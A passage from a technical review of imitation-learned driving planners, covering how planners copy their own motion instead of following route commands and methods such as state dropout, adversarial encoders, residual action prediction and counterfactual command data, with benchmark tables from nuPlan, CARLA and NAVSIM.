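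### Decoy waypoints and wrong lanes

The learned model can also protect the car from a bad route. In one test, Rhinehart and colleagues made half of the waypoints decoys, which were heavily displaced copies of the other half. The soft penalty allows a path to end near any waypoint, and the model should steer the choice toward those that an expert could plausibly reach. The car completed 7 of 10 trips in the training town and 5 of 10 in the new one, compared with 100% in both towns without decoys.

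They then placed all the waypoints on the wrong side of the road and increased $\varepsilon$ to give the learned model more influence. In the training town, the car completed all ten trips and spent 0.34% of its time in the wrong lane. In the new town, it completed seven and spent 3.16% of its time in the wrong lane. When they described the goal only as a region 8 metres wide, which included the wrong lane and some ground beyond the road, the success rate in the training town was 48%.

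These tests used goals that an expert would be unlikely to choose. They do not show that the planner would detect a plausible mistake, such as a waypoint on the wrong side street, and a planner that follows its route should not be expected to. A large $\varepsilon$ helps keep the car from following misplaced waypoints, but in the example above it would also let the car drive straight past a correct left turn.

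### Building every plan on the route

Dauner and colleagues' PDM-Closed goes further by using the route to construct its candidate plans. It is a rule-based planner and works in five steps:

1. It searches the map for a sequence of lanes along the route and extracts their centreline.
2. It predicts that every other road user will keep its present speed and direction.
3. It creates 15 candidate plans from five target speeds, between 20% and 100% of the speed limit, and three positions: on the centreline or a metre to either side.
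4. It simulates four seconds of each candidate, including the errors of the steering controller, and scores the results for safety, progress and comfort.
5. It chooses the highest score, but brakes hard if even that plan would lead to a collision within two seconds.

Every candidate trajectory in PDM-Closed follows the route, so neither its speed nor the lane's appearance can lead it onto another road. On 1,118 nuPlan scenarios, run in closed loop with reactive traffic, it scored 92, while the best learned planner in the comparison scored 72 and PDM-Open scored 54.

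That protection is easy to lose if a learned network then adjusts the path. Dauner and colleagues also trained a network to adjust PDM-Closed's waypoints to match human driving more closely. The closed-loop score stayed at 92 when the network adjusted only the waypoints more than two seconds ahead, but fell to 58 when it adjusted all of them. A developer who imposes the route and then lets a learned network change the immediate path has to test the final output rather than the plan before the adjustment.

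A similar problem can arise when a learned network proposes the candidates and a separate rule selects the one that fits the command, because the rule can't choose a turn the network didn't propose. If each candidate is drawn independently and has a 1% chance of being a left turn, a set of 64 will contain no left turn about 53% of the time. Constructing some candidates directly from the route avoids this.

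PDM-Closed's reliability also depends on a correct map and accurate positions for other road users, both of which nuPlan supplies without error. Real positioning is less exact. In Jaeger and colleagues' simulated tests, the satellite position was wrong by about 0.7 metres on average before filtering and by less than 0.1 metres afterwards. A 1.8-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side, so the unfiltered error could use up most of that space. Filtering reduces the position error but doesn't correct an outdated map.

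The planner is also inflexible when the route is blocked, because it doesn't change lanes and its candidates shift sideways by at most a metre. A car 1.8 metres wide has to move at least 1.8 metres sideways to pass another of the same width centred on the same line. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested PDM-Closed on unusual situations, where it scored 42% overall, the best result among the planners tested. Even so, it stopped behind obstacles in some scenarios and passed a parked car in only one of ten, the one without oncoming traffic. To handle such cases, the developer has to add candidates that leave the centreline and later rejoin the route, with a check that they don't end on another road.

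## Limiting what the policy learns from its own motion

Even with a clearer route input, a policy can still rely on the vehicle's own motion to choose its actions. A developer can weaken that cue by leaving motion out of the input, hiding it at random during training, removing only the part that reveals the driver's previous action, or processing it separately from the scene. Researchers developed these methods to stop policies from copying their own motion, and judged the results mainly by how well the car drove. None of the researchers ran a command-swap test.

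### Leaving the motion out

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, compared different motion inputs on nuPlan. Their planner receives a map, the route, the traffic lights and up to two seconds of other road users' movements, and plans the next eight seconds. They tested each version on 280 ordinary scenarios and 280 hard ones, chosen because the rule-based planner PDM-Closed had done badly on them. The last row of the table shows a version with random hiding.

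| Information about the car | Ordinary, open loop | Ordinary, closed loop | Ordinary, reactive traffic | Hard, open loop | Hard, closed loop | Hard, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion history | 90.3 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 86.8 | 52.0 | 49.3 |
| Position and heading only | 81.1 | 86.0 | 79.4 | 71.4 | 68.4 | 63.1 |
| The same, plus speed | 86.4 | 81.3 | 75.8 | 82.3 | 68.2 | 62.5 |
| The same, plus acceleration | 87.7 | 81.8 | 74.5 | 84.5 | 68.7 | 54.9 |
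| The same, plus steering angle | 88.5 | 83.3 | 77.5 | 85.9 | 65.2 | 56.0 |
| All six values, with random hiding | 87.1 | 86.5 | 80.6 | 83.3 | 72.7 | 61.7 |

The planner given motion history matched the recorded driving most closely but drove worst in closed loop, which is consistent with the copycat problem. On ordinary scenarios, the planner given only position and heading drove better than any version that always received speed as an input. Its coordinates are centred on the car, so position and heading contain almost no information about motion.

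Cheng and colleagues give two different scores in ordinary reactive traffic, 77.5 and 74.8, for the same planner with all six values and no hiding, so differences of less than about three points may be chance.

The advantage of leaving motion out also depended on training the planner to recover from small displacements. In some examples, the researchers shifted the car slightly, recentred the coordinates on its new position, and trained the planner to return to the recorded path. Without these examples, the planner given only position and heading scored 71.9 in ordinary closed-loop driving, while the one also given speed and acceleration scored 80.7. Removing the speed input without adding such examples may therefore make a planner drive worse.

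The planner needs some of the lost information for braking. Suppose a planner without a speed input plans for 40 km/h when the car is travelling at 50 km/h. Braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 15 metres to stop from 40 km/h and 24 metres from 50 km/h. If the planner allows only 15 metres, the car has to brake at more than 6 m/s². Removing speed, acceleration and steering angle lowered open-loop scores by 7 points on ordinary scenarios and 15 on hard ones, which is consistent with this kind of error. In nuPlan, a separate controller follows the plan using the car's true speed, which may make up for some of the planner's mistakes.

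### Hiding it at random

A planner can instead train with its motion visible in some examples and hidden in others. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) used an early form of this method at Waymo in *ChauffeurNet*. Their planner receives overhead images of the road, the route and other road users, along with a trail of dots marking the car's positions over the past eight seconds. In half of the training examples, they erased every dot except the current position. They did this because the network might otherwise learn to stop at a stop sign only when the trail shows the car already slowing down.

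All five versions of their planner used this dropout, so comparing them does not isolate its effect. All five stopped for stop signs and red lights in simple simulated tests. The final version no longer stopped when the researchers removed the stop sign from 20 scenes, so it was responding to the sign. But the version that added only dropout to behaviour cloning did not recover in any of 20 tests that started the car off its normal path.

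*ChauffeurNet* also shows that when the trail is hidden, the predicted position for the next time step spreads out along the road, because the planner loses information about the car's speed. The single dot that remains also looks much like the trail of a car that has stood still for eight seconds. Bansal and colleagues had removed long stationary periods from their data, which should limit the confusion, but a developer can avoid it by explicitly marking when motion is hidden.

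Cheng and colleagues hide individual values instead. Their state dropout encoder works as follows:

1. It converts each of the six values (two for position, then heading, speed, acceleration and steering angle) into a vector and adds a code that identifies the value.
2. During training, it drops the vectors for speed, acceleration and steering angle at random. In the final planner, PlanTF, each has a 75% chance of being dropped.
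3. An attention layer gives each remaining vector a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and combines the weighted vectors into one.
4. When the planner drives, the encoder uses all six.

If the three motion values are dropped independently, all three are missing from 42% of training examples and all three are present in only 1.6%. The planner therefore has to learn to drive without them, although it still receives them on the road.

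Dropout raised the closed-loop scores by 2.7 to 7.5 points over the two published results for the same inputs without dropout. The planner with dropout drove about as well as the one given only position and heading, and better on hard scenarios with non-reactive traffic. Its open-loop scores were 6 and 12 points higher than that planner's. Dropout also made the planner less sensitive to its inputs. In one left turn, changing the steering angle from 0.15 to 0.5 radians made the planner without dropout plan a path off the road. The plan should change somewhat, because in a car with a 3-metre wheelbase those angles correspond to turning radii of about 20 and 5.5 metres, but it should still have stayed on the road.

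Closed-loop scores in ordinary traffic rose with the dropout rate, from 81.7 at 25% to 83.7 at 50% and 86.5 at 75%. The paper gives 77.3 for no dropout, but all three scores in that row are identical to those it gives elsewhere for a planner with dropout and no displaced training examples. The row may be mislabelled, so the comparison between dropout rates is more reliable than the comparison with no dropout.

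PlanTF scored well above the other purely learned planners in closed loop. It also beat PDM-Closed by 72.7 to 65.1 on the hard scenarios with non-reactive traffic, but that comparison is unfair to PDM-Closed because those scenarios were selected based on its failures.

### Whether dropout helps the command

Waymo (2018) says ChauffeurNet's dropout is meant to make the network respond correctly to its environment. That could mean following the lane more closely but still not following the route.

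The small network from the earlier example suggests when the command would benefit. Once that network had learned to use the motion, the average training push on its command weight fell from 0.5 to 0.095. If half of the examples hide the motion, the push in those examples is still 0.5, because the network has nothing else to go on. The average is then

$$0.5\times 0.5+0.5\times 0.095\approx 0.30,$$

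about three times as large as without dropout. If the command labels are accurate, this should help the network to learn what the command means before training ends.

Dropout cannot correct inaccurate labels. If the label is less reliable than the motion, as in the worked example of conflicting cues, the planner could learn to follow commands in training examples where the motion is hidden but still ignore them on the road, where the motion is visible.

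The toy network also has no camera. A real driving network could use the lane in its camera image in place of the hidden motion, so the push on the command might grow much less.

### Spreading the planner's attention

*CAR Planner*, a 2026 manuscript, proposes an alternative to dropout. The manuscript is anonymous and names no journal or conference, so its results are best treated as unreviewed. The planner has the same design as PlanTF but always keeps all six values. Its training discourages the attention layer from putting most of its weight on one or two of them.

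If $a_i$ is the weight on value $i$, the deviation from equal weights is

$$d=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{i=1}^{6}\left|a_i-\frac{1}{6}\right|.$$

The deviation is 0 when the weights are equal and 0.28 when one value has all the weight. Training adds a penalty whenever the average deviation in a batch exceeds 0.12, and the penalty grows for as long as the excess continues. This limit still allows one value to have 53% of the weight if the other five share the rest equally.

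A smaller weight doesn't necessarily mean the planner relies less on that value. The layer multiplies each weight by a vector the network also learns, so halving the weight on speed and doubling its vector leaves the result unchanged. The constraint may still change how the network learns, but small weights alone are not evidence that the shortcut is gone.

The manuscript includes its own run of PlanTF, which scored slightly lower than the published version.

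| Planner | Ordinary, closed loop | Ordinary, reactive traffic | Hard, closed loop | Hard, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same design, no restriction | 80.0 | 74.5 | 65.3 | 53.1 |
| PlanTF, rerun | 85.2 | 79.4 | 70.0 | 59.8 |
| PlanTF, as published | 86.5 | 80.6 | 72.7 | 61.7 |
| CAR Planner | 85.9 | 78.3 | 70.8 | 66.1 |

Only the result for hard scenarios with reactive traffic stands out. The comfort score in those scenarios also rose, from 88.2 without a restriction to 93.0 with dropout and 98.2 with the attention constraint. Limiting a planner's use of its own motion therefore doesn't have to make the ride rougher, at least when the planner still receives the motion values while driving.

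The manuscript also tests reliance on motion by removing the steering angle. In ordinary reactive traffic, this lowered PlanTF's score by 6.6 points and CAR Planner's by 0.3. On hard scenarios with non-reactive traffic, CAR Planner lost 2.2 points and PlanTF lost 0.8. A planner that used the steering angle properly would also lose something without it, so a small loss is weak evidence that a shortcut is absent.

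### Removing only the previous action

Hiding the past removes useful information along with the misleading part. The method that Wen and colleagues proposed in 2020 tries to separate the two. It trains three networks together:

1. An encoder $E$ compresses the two latest observations into a short list of numbers, $e_t$.
2. A decoder $F$ uses $e_t$ to predict the expert's next action, $a_t$.
3. An adversary $D$ receives the encoded observations and the true next action, and tries to work out the previous action, $a_{t-1}$.
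4. Training improves the adversary's guesses, while changing the encoder to make those guesses worse without spoiling the decoder's prediction.

The adversary receives $a_t$ because consecutive actions resemble each other. If a driver brakes at 0.30 and then at 0.32, removing everything about the first number would also remove most of what the decoder needs to predict the second. Because the adversary already has $a_t$, information that the two actions share does not improve its prediction, so training does not push the encoder to remove that information.

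The encoder also adds random noise to $e_t$ and pays a penalty for the amount of information it passes on. The full objective is

$$\min_{E,F}\max_D\;\mathbb E\big[\ell(F(e_t),a_t)\big]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_E(e_t)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)-\alpha\,\ell\big(D(\mu_t,a_t),a_{t-1}\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the prediction error and $\mu_t$ is the encoded observation before noise is added. The middle term, the information penalty, measures how far the distribution of $e_t$ is from standard random noise. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the adversary.

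The tests used the six simulated robots described earlier. The table shows average rewards, where higher is better.

| Robot | One observation | Two observations | Two, with history dropout | Adversarial method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 830 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 223 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 577 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −80 | −54 | −10 |
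| Walker2d | 363 | 592 | 283 | 1,296 | 2,428 |
| HalfCheetah | −38 | 820 | 406 | 1,250 | 1,336 |

The adversarial method did better than ordinary cloning on all six robots, while history dropout did worse on five. These robots can get their joint velocities only from the earlier observation, so hiding it removes information they need to move. PlanTF's dropout may have worked better because a car can often follow a sensible path without its exact speed as an input.

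Tests on Hopper confirmed that the method removed the intended information. Wen and colleagues trained a policy with the adversary but without the information penalty, then trained another network to recover the previous action from $e_t$ and $a_t$. That network's error was 16 times as large as with ordinary cloning, and about the same as when it had only $a_t$. The policy's error in predicting the next action rose about tenfold, but its reward more than doubled.

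The method carries a risk for a driving policy that did not arise with the robots, since none of them received a route. If the command has been "left" for several seconds, it helps to predict the driver's previous action as well as the next one. Training may then lead an encoder that processes the command to discard part of it. Giving the command directly to the decoder would avoid this. The method also needs adapting to cameras, because Wen and colleagues found no significant improvement with image inputs.

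### Predicting the change in action

Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, avoid the adversary by dividing the network in two:

1. A memory network receives the current and past images and learns to predict the change in action, $r_t=a_t-a_{t-1}$.
2. An intermediate layer of that network provides a summary of the past, $m_t$.
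3. A policy network receives the current image and $m_t$, and predicts the full action $a_t$.
4. The two train at the same time, but the policy's errors do not alter the memory network, so they cannot train it to store the previous action.

Holding the accelerator steady and holding the brake steady both produce a change of zero, so the memory network doesn't need to distinguish them, but it must detect a pedestrian who makes the driver switch from one pedal to the other. Such changes are uncommon. In 69% of the frames in the driving data, the controls moved by less than about 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1.

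The mathematical argument starts from how much $m_t$ adds to a prediction of $a_t$ when the previous action is already known. With $I$ for shared information and $H$ for uncertainty, this is

$$I(m_t;a_t\mid a_{t-1})=H(r_t\mid a_{t-1})-H(r_t\mid m_t,a_{t-1})\ge H(r_t\mid a_{t-1})-H(r_t\mid m_t).$$

The equality holds because, once $a_{t-1}$ is known, the next action and the change in action contain the same information. The inequality holds because removing a known quantity can't reduce uncertainty. The network can't affect $H(r_t\mid a_{t-1})$, so predicting the change more accurately raises the minimum amount of new information in $m_t$. Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee that all information about the previous action is removed.

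They tested the method on CARLA's NoCrash benchmark, using 100 hours of training data and setting the speed input to zero for every method. The table gives results per 100 trips in dense traffic, averaged over three trained policies. The last three columns are for the training town and weather.

| Method | Successes, new town | Successes, training town | Collisions | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
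| Current image only | 2.0 | 13.1 | 76.4 | 11.1 |
| Current and past images | 15.3 | 34.1 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| The same, with history dropout | 11.3 | 35.6 | 45.3 | 20.3 |
| Wen and colleagues' adversarial method | 8.3 | 31.2 | 34.4 | 35.3 |
| More weight on frames where the action changes | 16.3 | 41.9 | 33.9 | 24.8 |
| Extra labels from the expert | 12.0 | 42.7 | 35.0 | 23.0 |
| Predicting the change in action | 25.7 | 52.0 | 25.0 | 23.3 |

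History dropout reduced timeouts by 16 and increased collisions by 15. The policy was less likely to stay stopped, but the dropped images also showed how other vehicles were moving. Cheng and colleagues avoided this loss in PlanTF by hiding only the car's own motion and keeping the history of other road users.

Another experiment replaced the past images with copies of the current one while the car was moving and the policy had chosen to keep going. The ordinary history policy then stopped in 41% of cases, compared with 16% for the new method. Some of those stops may be cautious responses to losing information about how other vehicles are moving, but the difference fits the claim that the new method copies less.

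Much of the improvement seems to come from dividing the network rather than from predicting changes. When the memory network predicted the previous action itself, which it was supposed to leave out, the policy still completed 47.0 trips in the training town. Predicting the change raised that to 52.0, a small gain given a spread of about 5 between training runs. Dividing the network did not help when both halves received all the images, and success fell to 23.7. The benefit may come from making the policy network get most of its information from the current image.

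All versions also learned to predict speed from the images, the auxiliary task introduced with NoCrash, but none received the measured speed as input. The results therefore concern copying from past images. A planner that receives speed and acceleration could still learn a kinematic shortcut from those inputs.

### Processing motion and scene separately

AdaptiveAD, which Tang and colleagues presented in November 2025, keeps the ego state but confines it to one part of the planner. It is a modified version of VAD and makes its plan in four steps:

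1. A scene branch turns the camera images into an overhead map without using the ego state. It detects road users and lanes, and forms a plan from them.
2. A motion branch builds its own overhead map with the help of the ego state and forms another plan, using the car's motion to decide where on the map to look first.
3. A fusion module starts from a summary of the scene branch's map and compares the two plans.
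4. It assigns weights to information from both branches and produces the final path.

Without the ego state, the scene branch can't properly align images taken from different positions, so moving objects look blurred on its map. Tang and colleagues therefore train the scene branch to produce a map that resembles the motion branch's, especially around other road users. They also train the planner to predict a consistent road map whether the car follows the planned path or the recorded one.

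On nuScenes, AdaptiveAD had an average error of 0.47 metres and a collision rate of 0.12%, compared with 0.61 metres and 0.28% for VAD. The lower error came from later additions, not from separating the branches. Adding the second branch and the fusion module to the starting version raised the error from 0.57 to 0.62 metres, although the collision rate fell from 0.22% to 0.15%.

Tang and colleagues then changed the speed input of the trained planners.

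| Speed input | VAD, nuScenes error | AdaptiveAD, nuScenes error | VAD, NAVSIM score | AdaptiveAD, NAVSIM score | VAD, Bench2Drive score | AdaptiveAD, Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 0.47 m | 81.2 | 86.4 | 44.4 | 49.5 |
| Halved | 3.05 m | 2.41 m | 78.5 | 84.6 | 41.2 | 45.8 |
| Multiplied by 1.5 | 3.22 m | 2.74 m | 67.9 | 76.6 | 22.8 | 29.9 |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 4.08 m | 51.5 | 61.4 | 14.6 | 19.9 |

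The AdaptiveAD paper emphasises that VAD's error rose by 808% when the speed was zero, but AdaptiveAD's rose by 768%. When the speed was halved, AdaptiveAD had the larger percentage increase, 413% compared with 400%. Percentages make VAD look better because its error was higher to begin with, and AdaptiveAD's error increased by fewer metres. On Bench2Drive, however, zero speed lowered both planners' scores by about 30 points.

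AdaptiveAD drives better than VAD at every setting, but these results are little evidence that it depends much less on speed. An impossible speed of 100 m/s produced the clearest difference, raising VAD's nuScenes error to 14.93 metres and AdaptiveAD's to 5.06. As with the earlier tests of VAD, much of the error could come from a longer or shorter plan, so the figures don't show which road either planner would take.

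Information about the car's motion could also leak back into the scene branch, because the branch is trained to produce a map resembling one made with the ego state. Tang and colleagues argue that this leak is negligible but do not measure it. A developer could check by training a small network to predict the car's speed from the scene branch's map, much as Wen and colleagues tested for the previous action.

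### Checking the route after the change

None of these studies changed the route in a fixed scene, so their evidence about route compliance is indirect at best.

| Method | Route input during testing | Evidence about following it |
|---|---|---|
| ChauffeurNet | Route drawn on an overhead image | Completed drives on one route at a time |
| PlanTF | nuPlan's route | Closed-loop score that includes progress towards the goal, with one route per scenario |
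| CAR Planner | Same benchmark and planner design as PlanTF | The same kind of score |
| Adversarial method | None | None |
| Predicting the change in action | Command that selects an output branch | Trips that reached their destination, with no separate count of wrong turns |
| AdaptiveAD | Driving command | Lower error than VAD on turns, using only the recorded driver's command |

A developer who adopts one of these methods should run the command-swap test on the planner before and after the change, using the same junctions and training data, and compare how well the planner follows alternative commands in the two tests.

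Dropout also simplifies the two-by-two test described earlier. Because the planner was trained with its motion input sometimes hidden, the tester can hide it the same way instead of constructing neutral motion for each scene. If the planner then follows alternative commands more often, the motion input is still overriding those commands in normal driving.

With AdaptiveAD, researchers can also compare the scene branch's path with the final path, because each branch forms a preliminary path before the fusion module combines them. If the scene branch's path turns left as instructed but the final path goes straight on, the fusion module is giving the car's motion too much influence. If both paths go straight on, removing the ego state from the scene branch has not made it follow the command.

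The tester also has to check braking and comfort, since removing information to improve a planner's compliance may also remove what it needs for control. *ChauffeurNet* describes a suitable test, in which the car approaches a slower vehicle with 20 combinations of starting speed and speed difference. Some versions of the planner stopped behind the slower vehicle and stayed there, and others hit it. Repeating the test with the speed input visible and then hidden would show how much the planner's braking depends on that input. Junction tests should also start at several speeds, because a planner that turns left correctly from 25 km/h may not slow down in time from 50 km/h.

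## Changing the training data and the objective

Restricting the motion input doesn't change the recordings a policy learns from. In those recordings, the command nearly always agrees with the car's motion and lane, so a policy is penalized very little for ignoring the command. Randomly hiding the motion input makes the command more useful during training, but it doesn't add cases in which following the motion would be wrong. A developer can add such cases to the training data, and can also change the objective so that it penalizes the policy for taking the wrong road.

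The worked example of conflicting cues suggests how few extra cases might be enough. There, the motion was right in 95% of junction frames and the command label in 90%, so the best predictor followed the motion in a conflict. Suppose the developer copies some of these frames, changes the command to the manoeuvre the driver did not make, and supplies a target path that carries it out. The command is then right in every copy, and the motion points the other way in 95% of them. With $k$ copies for each original frame, the best predictor follows the command in a conflict if

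$$0.045+0.95k>0.095.$$

This requires $k$ to be above 0.053, or about one copy for every 19 original frames. If the lane also indicates the driver's manoeuvre, as in the example with three cues, one copy for every ten frames is enough. With one copy per frame, the command is correct in 91% of the cases where it conflicts with the motion.

A copy has the same images and motion as the original, so only the command can explain its different target. This method keeps all the inputs and changes how well each one predicts the target, whereas De Haan and colleagues repaired their policies by searching for the right inputs. The main difficulty with this method is that nobody drove the copy's target path.

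### Target paths for turns nobody made

Wu and colleagues created such copies for the training part of NavControl. It has 13,406 junction scenes and 30,737 combinations of scene and command, so 17,331 of the commands are alternatives to what the driver did. They made the target paths as follows:

1. They follow the map's connecting lane in the alternative direction, extend the route to 80 metres from the car, and compute its centreline.
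2. They take 4,096 candidate paths, which they made by grouping similar four-second paths from the recorded drivers.
3. They simulate every candidate in the scene and score its safety, comfort and progress. The alternative route replaces the recorded one, so the score measures progress along the new road.
4. For planners that learn by imitation, they choose the candidate with the best combination of compliance and PDM score, and use it in place of the driver's path.

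The candidates come from real driving, but from other places and often at other speeds, so the chosen path may not continue smoothly from the car's current motion. Because the other vehicles only replay their recordings, there may also be scenes where no candidate reaches the commanded road without a collision. Every candidate then has a combined score of zero, so choosing the highest no longer gives a sensible target. A developer could leave out those scenes or use a target path in which the car waits.

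All the scenes are within about two seconds of a junction, so the alternative commands never arrive early. A planner trained on these scenes could learn to turn as soon as the command changes. To prevent this, the developer would have to add copies in which the command comes well before the junction and the target path stays on the current road.

### Better compliance and worse driving

Wu and colleagues tested four planners on NavControl's test scenes, with and without the extra training data. As before, the table's estimate of alternatives obeyed assumes that the planner obeyed every original command. CM combines direction and driving quality, and the last column divides it by NAVI to approximate the PDM score of the plans that followed their command.

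| Planner | NAVI | Alternatives obeyed | PDM score, all plans | CM | PDM score, compliant plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSR | 62.8 → 70.2 | 35% → 48% | 68.8 → 61.8 | 49.9 → 48.6 | 79 → 69 |
| TransFuser | 67.5 → 81.5 | 43% → 68% | 83.4 → 72.6 | 59.4 → 62.6 | 88 → 77 |
| Hydra-MDP | 69.6 → 74.8 | 47% → 56% | 91.4 → 88.3 | 63.8 → 66.5 | 92 → 89 |
| NaviHydra | 73.9 → 87.6 | 54% → 78% | 91.4 → 88.0 | 67.6 → 77.5 | 91 → 88 |

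All four planners followed more commands, which is good evidence that missing examples were part of the problem. They also all drove worse, and SSR's driving declined so much that its CM fell despite better compliance.

The paper's explanation is that turns are harder than driving straight, so a planner that turns more will collide and leave the road more often. This can account for NaviHydra's loss. Its NAVI rose by 13.7 points and its PDM score fell by 3.4, so each newly compliant plan would have to lose about 25 points. The same calculation gives a loss of 77 points per plan for TransFuser, which would leave those plans with almost no score, and 95 for SSR, which is more than its average score. These two planners must therefore have become worse at manoeuvres they could already perform.

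The borrowed target paths may be one reason. TransFuser's comfort score fell from 99.8 to 89.9 and its collision score from 96.7 to 88.8. NaviHydra, which selects a candidate path instead of learning to copy one, lost only 2.8 points on comfort and 1.2 on collisions. If a target path begins at 25 km/h while the car is travelling at 40 km/h, a planner that copies it will learn to brake abruptly. Adjusting each target to begin at the car's speed would test this explanation. Some of TransFuser's decline could also come from the retraining itself, since the "before" figures are for its published network.

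Another option is to use fewer copies. NavControl has about 1.3 alternative commands per junction scene, far more than the one in 19 that is enough to change the result in the simple example. Real networks will need more than that minimum, but the paper doesn't report how compliance and driving quality change with the proportion of copies.

The gains may also be smaller in unfamiliar places. NAVSIM's training and test scenes share many locations, which allowed Löwens and colleagues to supply MemoryDrivoR with views from the training drives. A planner trained on NavControl may therefore have seen some test junctions under several commands. A stricter test would keep a whole city out of the training data.

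### Adding the command to the loss

Hydra-MDP and NaviHydra score a fixed set of candidate paths and choose the best. Separate outputs of the network predict whether each candidate would cause a collision, leave the road, and so on, and the simulation results supply the training labels. NaviHydra has an additional output, $p_i$, which predicts whether candidate $i$ will end on the commanded route. Its NAVI loss is

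$$\mathcal L_{\text{NAVI}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{4096}\big[y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big],$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the candidate ends on that route and 0 otherwise. When the command changes from "left" to "straight", the labels of many candidates change while the scene stays the same. An output that ignores the command can't fit both sets of labels. Each scene also provides 4,096 labels about the route, compared with the single target path that TransFuser learns from.

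While driving, NaviHydra adds the logarithms of its predictions, each with its own weight. The route has a weight of 0.25, staying on the road has 0.90, and resemblance to the recorded driver has only 0.01. Suppose the network gives a left-turn candidate a 99% chance of ending on the commanded road and a straight candidate a 1% chance. The left turn gains an advantage of

$$0.25\ln 99\approx 1.15.$$

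If the other predictions are equal, the planner chooses the straight candidate over the turn only if the network predicts that the straight one is at least 3.6 times as likely to stay on the road. The planner will therefore turn even if the turn is predicted to be slightly less likely to stay on the road, but will go straight if the predicted probabilities are 10% for the turn and 99% for the straight path. Wu and colleagues found the weights by a grid search and did not test whether the planner rejects such turns.

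They also removed parts of NaviHydra one at a time. "Trajectory gathering" gives the network the features of its overhead map at each point along a candidate path.

| Version | NAVI, ordinary test | NAVI, NavControl | PDM score, NavControl | CM, NavControl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the NAVI loss | 97.8 | 64.8 | 84.5 | 55.8 |
| Without trajectory gathering | 98.9 | 85.9 | 84.5 | 73.5 |
| Complete | 98.0 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 77.5 |

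Removing the NAVI loss lowers compliance by only 0.2 points on the ordinary test, which uses the recorded commands, but by 22.8 points on NavControl. (The ordinary test used a version with lidar and the NavControl test a version with cameras alone.)

The loss probably accounts for less than the full 22.8 points. The paper doesn't specify whether the version without the loss was trained on alternative commands. If it was trained only on the ordinary data, the comparison changes both the loss and the data. NaviHydra scored 73.9 with the loss but without the extra data, so in that case the loss would account for about 9 points and the extra data for about 14.

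Comparing NaviHydra with Hydra-MDP gives a similar estimate. After training on the alternative commands, Hydra-MDP reached 74.8 without the NAVI loss, while NaviHydra reached 85.9 with the loss but without trajectory gathering. Some of that 11-point difference may come from how NaviHydra combines the command with its image features. An effect of around 10 points is still substantial for one extra output, and unlike the extra data, it did not come with a lower PDM score.

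### From one frame to a whole manoeuvre

SimLingo applied the same principle to language, pairing invented instructions with matching paths. But success on single frames isn't enough. The model's open-loop success at lane changes did not carry over to closed-loop driving when Xie and colleagues tested it. The two tests also differed in other ways, including their wording, so the gap has no single clear cause.

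One possible cause of goal compliance failures is that an invented training example usually shows only how to begin a manoeuvre. Suppose a recorded driver stayed in lane, and a developer adds an instruction to move left and an invented path that starts from the centre of the lane. Once the policy has moved a metre to the left, it needs an example that starts there, with the car already at an angle and the instruction still in force. Recordings of drivers who kept their lane don't provide one. A developer can generate more examples that start from points along the invented path, or let the policy drive during training.

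### When the expert is too predictable

The expert's habits also determine how reliable the rival cues are. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) studied this in CARLA with a planner that receives the exact positions of surrounding objects instead of camera images. It learned from about 500,000 samples of driving by PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert. Because the inputs are separate objects, the researchers could move or rotate one without changing anything else.

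In one test, construction work blocked the car's lane and oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pass. The planner waited when the car pointed straight ahead. When the researchers rotated the car by 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal driving speed despite the oncoming traffic. This happened in all four obstacle scenarios they tested. PDM-Lite begins to steer around an obstacle only when the road is clear, and the dataset contains only successful manoeuvres, so in training a rotated car always meant that it was safe to continue. The training data already included slightly shifted and rotated starting positions, which reduced the effect but did not remove it.

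A planner can learn a kinematic shortcut even without a speed input. In preliminary experiments, Gerstenecker and colleagues found that adding the current speed made the planner worse overall, which they attribute to causal confusion. Without that input, however, the planner chose a stopping point closer to a crossing pedestrian at higher speed limits, apparently because it estimated the car's speed from the speed limit, a less accurate cue.

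They recommend more varied experts and scenarios. Applied to junctions, this could mean an expert that sometimes slows down before going straight and sometimes brakes late for a turn. In the worked example, suppose such variation lowers the reliability of the motion cue from 95% to 85%, while the label stays at 90%. When they conflict, the label is now right with probability

$$\frac{0.15\times0.90}{0.15\times0.90+0.85\times0.10}\approx0.61,$$

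so the best predictor follows the command. This would be easy to arrange in a simulator and wouldn't require target paths for imaginary turns. However, Gerstenecker and colleagues did not retrain their planner with a more varied expert, so the benefit remains a prediction.

### Training on the policy's own motion

In closed-loop training, the policy drives in a simulator and learns from the results of its actions. If it fails to slow down and misses a left turn, its reward falls. The recordings used for imitation learning never contain this mistake, because every driver who turned left had slowed down first.

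An October 2026 preprint by Canevaro, Schmidt and colleagues, *DriveMLP*, tests this approach on nuPlan with a small network that outputs steering and acceleration. Other vehicles replay their recorded paths while the policy drives, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network to increase its total reward. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the reward at each step is

$$r_t=0.7\exp\left(-\frac{\delta_t}{3\kappa_t}\right)+0.3\exp\left(-\frac{|v_t-v_t^*|}{4}\right).$$

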